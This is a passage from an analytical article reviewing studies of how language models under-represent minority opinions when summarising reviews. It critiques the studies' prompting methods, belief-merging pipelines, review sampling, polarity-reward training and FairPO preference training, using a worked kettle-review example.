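BUR comes from BARTScore, which may put each side's share near half regardless of what the summary contains. If so, an improvement means more space for the majority. On the 75/25 review sets, adding the count to step-by-step reasoning lowered SOF from about 0.12 to 0.11 in every model except Llama 8B. With two groups, this corresponds to the majority's share rising from about 51% to 53%. This change brings the summaries closer to proportional representation, but it doesn't help a reader worried about missing complaints.

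Huang and colleagues' other measure, the sentence classifier behind SPD, doesn't show that counting makes the summaries follow the reviews more closely either. The figures below are calculated here from the paper's published gaps, assuming the summaries always leaned positive. For GPT-3.5, counting lowered the positive share of the summaries from 79% to 76% when a quarter of the reviewers were positive, and from 91% to 88% when three quarters were. Both shares moved closer to the reviewers' own, but the difference between them stayed at 12 points, when it should be 50. Across the five models, the difference was 12 to 21 points without counting and 12 to 17 with it.

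A summary that states the count may also get a better SPD score simply because the program splits "six are positive and two are negative" into one positive statement and one negative one. If eight of a summary's ten statements were positive, adding these two would lower the positive share from 80% to 75%.

### What if the model already knows the numbers?

In the REFER study, the fairest results came from the oracle prompt, which gives the model the true number of reviews on each side. Comparing these results with REFER's could show how much miscounting reduces fairness, but the study doesn't give exact figures for the oracle prompt or report how often the models' own counts were right.

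Zhang and colleagues had already tried something similar on their PerspectiveSumm benchmark in 2023. They describe their prompt as adding a definition of fairness, but the published version for the Claritin tweets contains no definition. It gives the percentages of tweets written by men and by women, with an instruction to keep the same proportions in the summary, so it is another oracle prompt. The table shows the unfair rate, measured by word matching, without and with this addition.

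| Collection | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Claritin tweets | 51.11 → 47.48 | 47.04 → 45.26 |
| Yelp reviews | 21.80 → 21.73 | 21.80 → 23.13 |
| Election tweets | 72.67 → 67.04 | 60.07 → 68.44 |

GPT-3.5 improved by about 49 summaries out of 1,350 on Claritin and by one out of 1,500 on Yelp. Llama 2 got worse on two of the three collections, and some of its summaries included stray remarks about their own fairness. GPT-3.5's SOF also rose on all three collections. On Claritin it rose from 0.17 to 0.98, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the summaries now favoured one gender.

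The Claritin improvement is puzzling because the tweets weren't marked by gender, and a model can't work out which ones men wrote just from the fact that they wrote 20% of them.

In one of the study's examples, such a prompt made smoothing worse. Without the percentages, GPT-3.5 called the reviews of Claritin "mixed" and mentioned side effects. When the prompt included the percentages, it concluded that the drug gives effective relief, and this version counts as fair. Yet the writer of one tweet still felt terrible after two Claritin, five aspirins and a bag of cough drops. The new summary may represent men and women in the right proportions, but it leaves out the disagreement about whether the drug works.

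### Do questions bring out the disagreement?

A model can also answer a series of questions about the reviews and then write the summary from its answers. Aghaebe and colleagues compared this method with asking directly for a summary. They tested four models on their film reviews and used an LLM judge that gave scores out of 10.

| Model | Contrast, direct | Contrast, questions | Groundedness, direct | Groundedness, questions |
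|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 2.66 | 8.73 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 2.78 | 8.19 | 3.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 2.13 | 4.96 | 2.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.72 |

The questions helped only the smallest model, which often failed to write a summary at all when asked directly. For both Qwen models, the contrast score fell by more than half. Aghaebe and colleagues suggest that the answers may mainly reflect the majority. A model asked "Is the lid any good?" may give a single verdict, and a summary based on that answer can't recover the other side. Asking "How many buyers praised the lid, and how many criticised it?" would keep both sides.

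Groundedness also fell by more than half for the Qwen models, so the judge found many claims that the reviews didn't support. Losing a minority opinion wouldn't add unsupported claims, so the method must have had another fault. Yet all four models had a higher BERTScore against the critics' consensus with questions than without, so a researcher who relied on that score would have picked the method that was worse at showing disagreement.

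The direct request asked for "the full range of opinions", but the summary in its worked example plays down the negative ones. Three of the nine sample reviews of a Percy Jackson film are clearly negative, and one calls it a "slapdash" imitation of Harry Potter. The example summary says that the film "may seem like just another Harry Potter knockoff" and then praises the cast, the plot and the mythology, so the criticism becomes a first impression that the film overcomes. A prompt with an example that reported the split might have scored higher, but Aghaebe and colleagues didn't test one.

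### Temperature and length

Temperature here is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words, and is unrelated to the temperature used to turn BARTScores into shares. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the Claritin tweets at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and found that the unfair rate and the average shortfall both fell as the temperature rose.

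They published one example of a summary that became fair at a higher temperature. At temperature 0, the summary has 35 words and reports relief from allergies, better nights without snoring and worries about overdosing. At temperature 1, it has 60 words and reports the relief and the worries but leaves out the snoring. It counts as fair, although its main addition, that many users were satisfied, repeats praise already in the summary.

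Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also made the summaries harder to follow. Annotators read 20 summaries at each setting, and their average coherence rating fell from 4.3 to 3.7 out of 5.

Zhang and colleagues also asked for summaries of one, three or five sentences. The three-sentence summaries were the fairest and the one-sentence summaries the least fair. Arithmetic partly explains this. Under their rule, a kettle summary has to give happy buyers at least 60% of its statements and unhappy buyers at least 20%. A summary with only one or two statements can't meet both minimums, but one with two compliments and one complaint can.

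Length alone doesn't explain why five-sentence summaries did worse than three-sentence ones, since a summary with four compliments and one complaint would also pass. The five-sentence summaries may simply have been bad, as annotators rated their readability at 2.9 out of 5, against 4.6 for three sentences. The one-sentence summaries read well, but annotators found a factual error in 70% of them, compared with 55% at three sentences and 40% when the model chose the length. With so few summaries per setting, these differences are only suggestive.

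#### How many reviews to include

The amount of input can matter as well as the length of the output. In the DeliberationBank study, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, average scores rose as the number of comments increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Ten opinions should be easier to cover than a hundred, but the score also rewards informativeness, and a summary of ten comments may contain less information.

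*Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) recommends giving the model fewer reviews. A program sorts the opinions into groups, draws a small sample that keeps the groups' proportions, and passes only the sample to the model. The paper reports that the resulting summaries reflect the diversity of opinions better and overemphasise the majority less.

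Such a sample preserves the overall split but can easily miss a rare complaint. Suppose 800 people review a kettle, a quarter of them are unhappy, and eight of the unhappy buyers report a leak. A sample of six happy and two unhappy buyers has about an 8% chance of including a leak, and if the sample doesn't include one, changing the prompt can't recover the complaint.

### Does it matter which review comes first?

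Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested the effect of order with 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, all about the same length. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders, with a prompt asking for an overview that "fairly represents all sides". Every article appeared in every position, so differences between the articles can't explain any effect of position.

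The summaries resembled an article more when it came first. Its BERTScore was 0.021 to 0.038 higher in first place than in second or third, whichever side it took. Scores for second and third place did not differ significantly. Position had a modest effect, explaining 4% to 7% of the variation in the scores.

The two other measures, ROUGE-L and SummaC, showed no significant effect. Ma attributes this to the model borrowing the first article's vocabulary and framing without necessarily taking more facts from it. But when Ri and colleagues tested SummaC on summaries with known content, its scores had almost no correlation with the share of main points included. So the first article might also have contributed more points without SummaC detecting it.

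DeliberationBank tested for the same effect and did not find it. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-30B summarised 500 and then 1,000 comments on tariffs and on AI, and the trained judge estimated how well each summary represented each comment. The scores did not consistently rise or fall from the start of the list to the end.

These results don't contradict each other, because the studies differ in several ways:

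| | Ma | DeliberationBank |
|---|---|---|
| Sources per summary | 3 articles | 500 or 1,000 comments |
| Length of each source | 300 to 1,600 words | Short |
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-30B |
| What the score measures | Similarity of wording and meaning | Predicted satisfaction of the commenter |
| Order | All six orders | Apparently one fixed order |

The number of sources probably matters most. A summary of three articles can take its framing from the first, but one comment in a thousand is unlikely to set the tone. DeliberationBank also averaged the scores over groups of 20 neighbouring comments. Even an advantage of 0.1 for the first comment alone would raise its group's average by only 0.005, too little to notice on a graph. The study is good evidence against a steady decline down a long list, but not against an advantage for the first few comments.

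Eight kettle reviews are few, like Ma's articles, and short, like the comments, so neither study shows whether the first review would have more influence on the summary. A shop could easily test this by summarising the same reviews with the complaints first, in the middle and last.

Positional bias is most dangerous when reviews are sorted by opinion, for example from five stars down to one, because any advantage for the first position would then always go to the same side. Ma cites work by Olabisi and Agrawal on tweets grouped by dialect, in which summaries could favour whichever group came first. Shuffling the reviews prevents a consistent advantage for one side, though a single summary may still depend on the shuffle. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* lists changing the order among the lightweight remedies researchers have tried for positional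 bias.

Order could matter within a single review too. Many reviews open with praise and end with a complaint, so a model that focused on the opening would make the reviewer sound happier. Alessa and colleagues measure this focus by cutting each review into thirds and counting how often the summary is clearly closer to the first third than to the middle one. Their score leaves out the last third, where such a complaint would be.

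### A prompt for the kettle reviews

The prompt below tells the model to count before it writes the summary. It hasn't been tested, but it avoids several of the problems described above. It includes a category for mixed reviews, has the model count individual complaints as well as the two sides, and doesn't use the word "balanced".

> Here are eight numbered reviews of a kettle. First, list every point the reviewers make, with the numbers of the reviews that make it. Where reviewers contradict each other about a feature, list both sides together. Then count how many reviews are positive, negative and mixed overall. Finally, write a summary of up to 40 words for shoppers. State the overall count, include every complaint with the number of people who made it, and point out any feature reviewers disagree about.

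For the original eight reviews, the summary should read something like "Six of eight buyers liked it for its speed and looks; one reported a leak and one a broken lid." If a model skips the list, as Llama 8B skipped its count, it may help to request the list and the summary separately. The user can then also correct the list before the model writes the summary.

The list makes the output easier to check. The overall counts should add up to eight, and each review number beside "leak" should point to a review that mentions a leak. Every complaint on the list should also appear in the summary. If one doesn't, the model identified it but left it out. If a complaint in the reviews is missing from both the list and the summary, it was lost earlier, either in reading the reviews or in choosing what to list, and a longer summary wouldn't help.

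Quantities need a separate check, because a model can count one leak correctly and still write "a few reported leaks". If two of the happy buyers praised the lid, the summary should say that buyers disagreed about it, not just that one lid broke. With hundreds of reviews, a 40-word summary can't include every complaint, so the prompt would need a rule for choosing among them, such as putting safety problems first.

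Another test is to run the prompt several times with the reviews in a different order each time. If only some of the summaries mention the leak, a single good result was partly luck. A final test is to reverse the balance, with six unhappy buyers and two happy ones. The summary should then still include the praise as the minority opinion. Most of the older models did worst in this case on Amazon reviews.

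## Does settling the balance before writing, or training for it, work better?

The published studies don't compare the two approaches on the same reviews, and neither approach has a clear record of protecting minority opinions. Settling the balance first has made weak models far more reliable, but the best-documented method discards most of the balance before writing starts. Training has reduced models' consistent bias towards one sentiment, though the tests used models from 2024 or earlier and don't show whether minority opinions were better represented.

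### Seven verdicts per film

Aghaebe and colleagues take the decision about balance away from the model that writes the summary. They use belief merging, a technique from logic for combining the views of people who contradict each other into one consistent set of views. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, reads each review and extracts the critic's opinion of up to seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. A positive opinion scores 1 and a negative one 0, and the method allows scores in between. It ignores aspects that the critic doesn't mention.
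2. A program considers every way of giving each aspect a single verdict, 1 for good or 0 for bad. Seven aspects allow 128 combinations.
3. For each combination, the program adds up the distances to all the critics' scores. It keeps the combination with the smallest total, or averages the best ones if they tie.
4. A language model turns each verdict into a sentence, such as "The script lacks depth and coherence", and then turns the sentences into a paragraph.

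The 914 test films have about 94 reviews each, averaging 21 words. The model that writes the summary receives only the verdicts, not the reviews.

### Why this is a majority vote

The search through 128 combinations is unnecessary. The total distance is a sum over aspects, and the verdict on the plot adds the same amount regardless of the verdict on the pacing. The program could therefore choose the verdict for each aspect separately and get the same answer.

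Suppose *n* critics scored the plot and their scores add up to *S*. A verdict of "good" is at a distance of 1 minus the score from each critic, or *n* − *S* in total. A verdict of "bad" is at a total distance of *S*. "Good" therefore has the smaller total distance exactly when the average score, *S*/*n*, is above one half. If every score is 0 or 1, choosing the verdict with the smaller total distance is the same as taking a majority vote.

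If 51 of 94 critics liked a film's plot and the rest disliked it, calling the plot good contradicts 43 critics and calling it bad contradicts 51, so the verdict is "good". The verdict is also "good" for a film whose plot all 94 critics liked. The writing model gets the same input for both films, with no indication that 43 critics disliked the first plot.

Disagreement remains visible only when critics tie exactly, which gives a value of 0.5. Such ties are rare in large groups. Even if each of 94 critics tossed a coin, they would split 47 to 47 only about 8% of the time. An aspect that no critic mentioned would also get 0.5, because neither verdict would contradict anyone. The published prompt defines only 1 and 0, so the writing model would have no instructions for a value in between.

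*On Egalitarian Belief Merging* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2014) shows that any belief-merging method that adds up distances is a "majority operator", whatever measure of distance it uses. This means that if enough people share one view, the result follows that view. This contradicts Aghaebe and colleagues' claim that their method finds a compromise "rather than collapsing disagreement through majority voting".

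Everaere and colleagues argue that following the majority makes sense when the aim is to find out what is true, because many independent judges are more likely to be right than a few. When the aim is to represent what a group thinks, as in opinion summarisation, they see a use for rules that also try to satisfy the people furthest from the result.

#### Would a fairer rule help?

Haret, Lackner and colleagues (2020), in *Proportional Belief Merging*, compare several rules on a three-to-one split. Three people want one set of four items, a fourth person wants a different four, and the group can have only four in total. The kettle's happy buyers also outnumber the unhappy ones three to one, so we can read the items as statements in a summary:

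- Minimising the total distance gives the majority all four places, as in Summary A.
- Helping the worst-off person first gives each side two places, as in Summary C.
- A proportional rule gives the majority three places and the minority one, as in Summary B. Under this rule, a person's first item counts as 1, the second as a half, the third as a third, and so on, so the minority's first item is worth more than the majority's fourth.

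Replacing the rule wouldn't fix the film summaries, though, because each aspect gets a verdict of 0 or 1, which can't show that critics disagreed about it. Suppose three quarters of the critics liked all seven aspects of a film and the rest disliked all seven. A proportional rule would mark one or two aspects as bad to give the minority its share, even though most critics liked every aspect.

#### What happens to the kettle

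The method can also exaggerate a complaint, because it ignores reviewers who don't mention an aspect. Suppose three buyers praise the kettle's speed, three praise its looks and two praise its lid, while one reports a broken lid and another a leak. When judging opinion on leaks, the method would count only the buyer who reported one.

| Aspect | Praised | Criticised | Distance if "good" | Distance if "bad" | Verdict |
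|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Good |
| Looks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Good |
| Lid | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Good |
| Holding water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Bad |

A model given these verdicts might write "A fast, good-looking kettle with a sturdy lid, but it leaks." This summary omits the broken lid and presents a single leak as true of the kettle in general. Something similar could easily happen with films, since a critic can't discuss seven aspects in 21 words. A verdict on pacing may come from a handful of critics but look exactly like a verdict on plot from fifty.

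### What do the scores show?

The main argument for belief merging is that its coverage scores vary less. When the models summarised the reviews directly, their average coverage scores from the LLM judge ranged from 1.45 to 7.17 out of 10. With belief merging, they ranged from 6.88 to 7.21. The last column below shows how much each contrast score changed from the direct summaries.

| Model | Coverage | Polarity | Contrast | Prevalence | Groundedness | Change in contrast |
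|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.88 | 7.60 | 5.13 | 6.23 | 8.52 | −1.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.13 | 7.18 | 6.71 | 6.93 | 8.20 | +0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.03 | 7.06 | 6.63 | 6.80 | 8.17 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.21 | 7.23 | 6.79 | 6.96 | 8.31 | +3.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.89 | 6.88 | 6.42 | 6.62 | 7.94 | +5.24 |

The Llama models improved most. They had often failed to write a summary at all, but with belief merging they wrote coherent ones. Aghaebe and colleagues conclude that organising the opinions first can substitute for a more capable model. However, a model with 72 billion parameters had already extracted the opinions from the reviews, so Llama 3.2 3B only had to turn seven digits into a paragraph. Testing the conclusion would require the small models to extract the opinions themselves.

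With belief merging, GPT-5's contrast score fell from 6.66 to 5.13 and its prevalence score from 6.83 to 6.23, while its polarity and groundedness scores rose. Both drops are expected, since the method removes nearly all information about how the critics were divided. The other four models' scores are harder to explain, because they averaged 6.4 to 6.8 for showing disagreement even though, apart from ties, nothing in their input showed that critics disagreed about any aspect.

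The scores don't seem to come from the judge automatically giving full marks to films without any disagreement. If 60% of the films had scored 10 for that reason, the average would have been at least 6, even if the rest scored 0. But the summaries that models wrote after answering a series of questions averaged only 2.0 to 2.8 for contrast on the same films.

The judge more likely rewards contrast between aspects, as Llama 3.2 3B's summary of *The Words* suggested. The judge gave high scores to summaries written without information about where critics disagreed, which is good evidence that it isn't measuring disagreement and also casts doubt on the direct summaries' contrast scores. Aghaebe and colleagues describe the merged verdicts as balancing evaluations across aspects, and that does tell a reader more than an average verdict would.

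#### Five faults from one digit

The summaries of *The Words* raise doubts about the groundedness scores too. Critics evidently disliked the plot, so every model received the same 0 for it. GPT-5 turned that into "thin plotting", while Llama 3.2 3B called the plot shallow, Llama 3.1 8B underdeveloped, Qwen3-4B disjointed and Qwen3-14B incoherent. A thin plot and an incoherent one are different complaints, and the models must have made up these reasons, because the prompts contain neither the reviews nor the film's title.

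Such guesses will sometimes be right, because at least one critic will probably call a disappointing plot thin. But average groundedness scores of 7.9 to 8.5 still seem too high for summaries whose details are guesswork.

The summaries must also be fairly generic. Ignoring ties, the 914 films share at most 128 possible inputs, an average of at least seven films per input. The models ran at a temperature of zero, so a model should write nearly the same summary for any two films with the same verdicts. The judge still gave these summaries about 7 out of 10 for coverage, perhaps partly because it was prompted to focus on the same seven aspects that the pipeline always covers.

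For the three models that had done well with direct summaries, belief merging lowered the BARTScore against the critics' consensus, for example from −3.40 to −4.88 for Qwen3-4B. This suggests that the summaries lost detail.

Aghaebe and colleagues also tried a more elaborate writing prompt after the merging step. It changed each model's contrast score by at most 0.22, which they interpret as diminishing returns once the merging is done. A simpler explanation is that no prompt can restore a disagreement the model never receives.

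### Passing the shares on

The pipeline could keep its first step and drop the vote. For each aspect, the program would count the reviewers who praised it, criticised it, had mixed feelings or didn't mention it, then give the writing model those counts and the most common reason on each side. The model would receive "Plot: 51 positive, 43 negative" for the divided film and "Plot: 94 positive" for the other.

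Passing on the average score would be simpler, but it wouldn't separate lukewarm critics from divided ones.

For the kettle, the input would be "Speed: 3 praised it. Looks: 3 praised them. Lid: 2 praised it, 1 said it broke. Leaks: 1 reported one, 7 didn't mention any." A model could turn this into "Buyers liked its speed and looks. Two praised the lid but one said it broke, and one reported a leak." A second program could check every number in the summary against the counts.

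A summary as short as the critics' consensus can't report seven sets of numbers, so the program would need a rule for what to include, such as the overall split and the aspect that divided critics most. Its counts would also omit any complaint that the extracting model missed in the first step.

This repair is untested. The closest evidence comes from the REFER study of prompts, where models wrote the fairest summaries when given the true number of reviews on each side. A direct test would use pairs of films with the same seven majority verdicts but different splits. If the repair works, readers should be able to tell from the summaries which film divided the critics more.

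### Choosing the reviews first

Another way to settle the balance in advance is to control which reviews the model reads. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization*, from July 2026, classifiers label the sentiment, emotion and topic of every review. A program then selects a small set with roughly the same mix of labels as the whole collection, and GPT-5 summarises only that set.

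The researchers tested three versions of the selection program on reviews of Amazon electronics and New York hotels, and on posts about the 2024 US presidential election. The table shows average results for 20 selected reviews or posts. The topic score is an F1 score comparing the topics in the sample with those in the full collection.

| Selection | Topic score | Similarity to the summary of all reviews | Reduction in text |
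|---|---|---|---|
| Matched on labels (three versions) | 0.65 to 0.68 | 0.85 to 0.87 | About 97.5% |
| Random | 0.57 | 0.77 | About 98% |

The loss is modest, and the input is much shorter. For one hotel, the selection cut it from more than 54,000 tokens to about 1,500. Matching on sentiment alone worked less well, giving a topic score of 0.56, compared with 0.68 for matching on all three labels in the same version. A sample can therefore have the right share of unhappy guests and still miss much of what they complained about.

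The similarity score doesn't show whether minority opinions are better represented. The paper argues that models overemphasise the majority when they read everything, yet it scores summaries by their similarity to one that GPT-5 writes after reading everything. If that summary leaves out a minority opinion, a sample that leads GPT-5 to leave it out again will tend to score higher. The topic score is more useful, but the researchers don't report it separately for rare topics.

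Rare topics may be less well represented than they would be in a random sample. In two of the three versions, the program sets a quota for each topic by multiplying its share of all reviews by the sample size and rounding to the nearest whole number. With a sample of 20, a topic that accounts for less than 2.5% of reviews gets a quota of zero, so the program rejects every review mainly about that topic.

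Suppose eight of 800 kettle reviews are mainly about leaks. Their quota is 0.2, which rounds to zero, so the sample will include none of them. A random sample of 20 would have about an 18% chance of including at least one. Reserving a few places for rare but serious complaints would avoid this. The researchers plan a version that lets analysts give priority to safety issues or minority viewpoints.

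### Rewarding the right balance

Training is meant to change the model's default behaviour, so that nobody has to organise the reviews first. In *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, Lei, Song and colleagues (2024) first trained Flan-T5-large, a small language model, to imitate human-written summaries. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own summaries, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that score well.

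The score is a weighted sum of three rewards, the main one being for matching the polarity of the reviews. A classifier estimates the probability that each sentence is positive, and the program averages these probabilities over the reviews and over the summary. The smaller the distance between the two averages, the higher the reward. If three quarters of the kettle's review sentences are positive, Summary B has a distance of zero, while A and C each have 0.25. The other two rewards are for keeping the content of the reviews and for writing fluently.

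The researchers tested the model on 200 Amazon products with up to 100 reviews each. They also trained another version on political news, where polarity runs from liberal to conservative. Lower distances are better.

| Summaries | Distance, products | Distance, political news |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4 | 0.175 | 0.213 |
| Flan-T5 before the rewards | 0.178 | 0.161 |
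| Flan-T5 with all three rewards | 0.153 | 0.139 |
| Flan-T5 with the polarity reward only | 0.125 | – |

After training with the rewards, a small model's summaries matched the balance of their sources more closely than GPT-4's did. In one example, the original model's summary of a hiking boot contained only praise, while the retrained model's summary ended by mentioning reports of blisters after a few months.

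With the polarity reward alone, the model's summaries were closer to the average sentiment of the reviews than the human-written summaries were, but their word overlap with the human-written ones fell from 29.2 to 25.2. With all three rewards, the overlap was 28.4. A model can evidently match the average sentiment while reporting less of what people said, so a lower distance isn't always an improvement.

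The same kind of classifier appears to have supplied both the reward and the test score, so the model may have learned the classifier's quirks. As a separate check, four specialists in language processing rated how far each summary's polarity was from that of the reviews, on a scale from zero (best) to two. The average rating fell from 0.45 before training with the rewards to 0.35 after, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.425. The published figures are consistent with only 20 summaries per system. If so, the improvement amounts to only a few points in total.

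Like other measures of average sentiment, the polarity reward can give a bland summary the same score as one that reports a split. It also doesn't distinguish between complaints, so mentioning a short cord could lower the average as much as mentioning the leak. Only the content reward might favour the summary that mentions the leak.

#### Training on pairs of summaries

Li and colleagues (2025) tried an adapted version of this training on Llama 3.1 8B. Equal Coverage on Amazon reviews barely improved, from 0.080 to 0.077, and training was too unstable to use on two other models. This was a weak test of the original method because their data had no human-written summaries for the model to imitate.

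Their own method, FairPO, trains a model on pairs of summaries instead:

1. The model summarises a set of reviews, and a program finds which sentiment the summary covers best and which it covers worst.
2. The program removes a tenth of the reviews, all from the best-covered sentiment, and the model summarises what remains. It then does the same for the worst-covered sentiment, starting again from the full set.
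3. Of the three summaries, the one with the best Equal Coverage score becomes the preferred example and the one with the worst becomes the rejected example.
4. Training makes the preferred summary more probable relative to the rejected one. Preferred summaries get more weight if they counteract the model's current lean. If recent summaries have under-covered praise, for example, a preferred summary that covers praise well counts for more.

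They trained on 1,000 sets of eight Amazon reviews, tested on 300, and averaged the results over three random splits of the data. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Equal Coverage | Coverage Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.080 → 0.069 | 0.019 → 0.004 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.084 → 0.063 | 0.028 → 0.005 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.083 → 0.062 | 0.025 → 0.004 |

Equal Coverage improved by 14% to 26%, and Coverage Parity by about 80%. More than half of the gain in Equal Coverage came from ordinary preference training, which used neither the reduced sets of reviews nor the extra weights. An LLM judge found the summaries no worse than the originals on fluency, relevance or factuality, but asking for fair proportions in the prompt made the Llama and Gemma summaries clearly worse on all three.

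Untrained people also compared summaries from FairPO with summaries from ordinary preference training, but not with summaries from the original models. They judged FairPO's summary fairer in 18 of 30 pairs and the other fairer in nine. Li and colleagues report this difference as significant, but a two-sided sign test on 18 against nine gives a *p* of about 0.12.

A better Equal Coverage score doesn't guarantee a more accurate overall verdict. In summaries of reviews for one tablet, the model with ordinary preference training wrote that the reviews were "generally positive", while the FairPO model called them "mixed". If most buyers were happy, the first description was more accurate, but the Equal Coverage score wouldn't reflect this.

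The large gain in Coverage Parity doesn't show that minority opinions did better either, because a preference for whichever side is larger can cancel out in that score. FairPO did clearly reduce the lean towards the same sentiment across all the sets.

Removing the lean towards complaints could even hurt unhappy minorities, because in the 2024 tests it often offset the majority's advantage. For Gemma 2 27B, removing only the lean would raise the lead of happy majorities over unhappy minorities from 0.009 to about 0.06. The better Equal Coverage scores suggest that FairPO also narrowed some gaps within individual sets, but they don't show whether those gaps were between majorities and minorities. Reporting coverage separately for mostly positive and mostly negative sets, as the 2024 study did, would show who gained.
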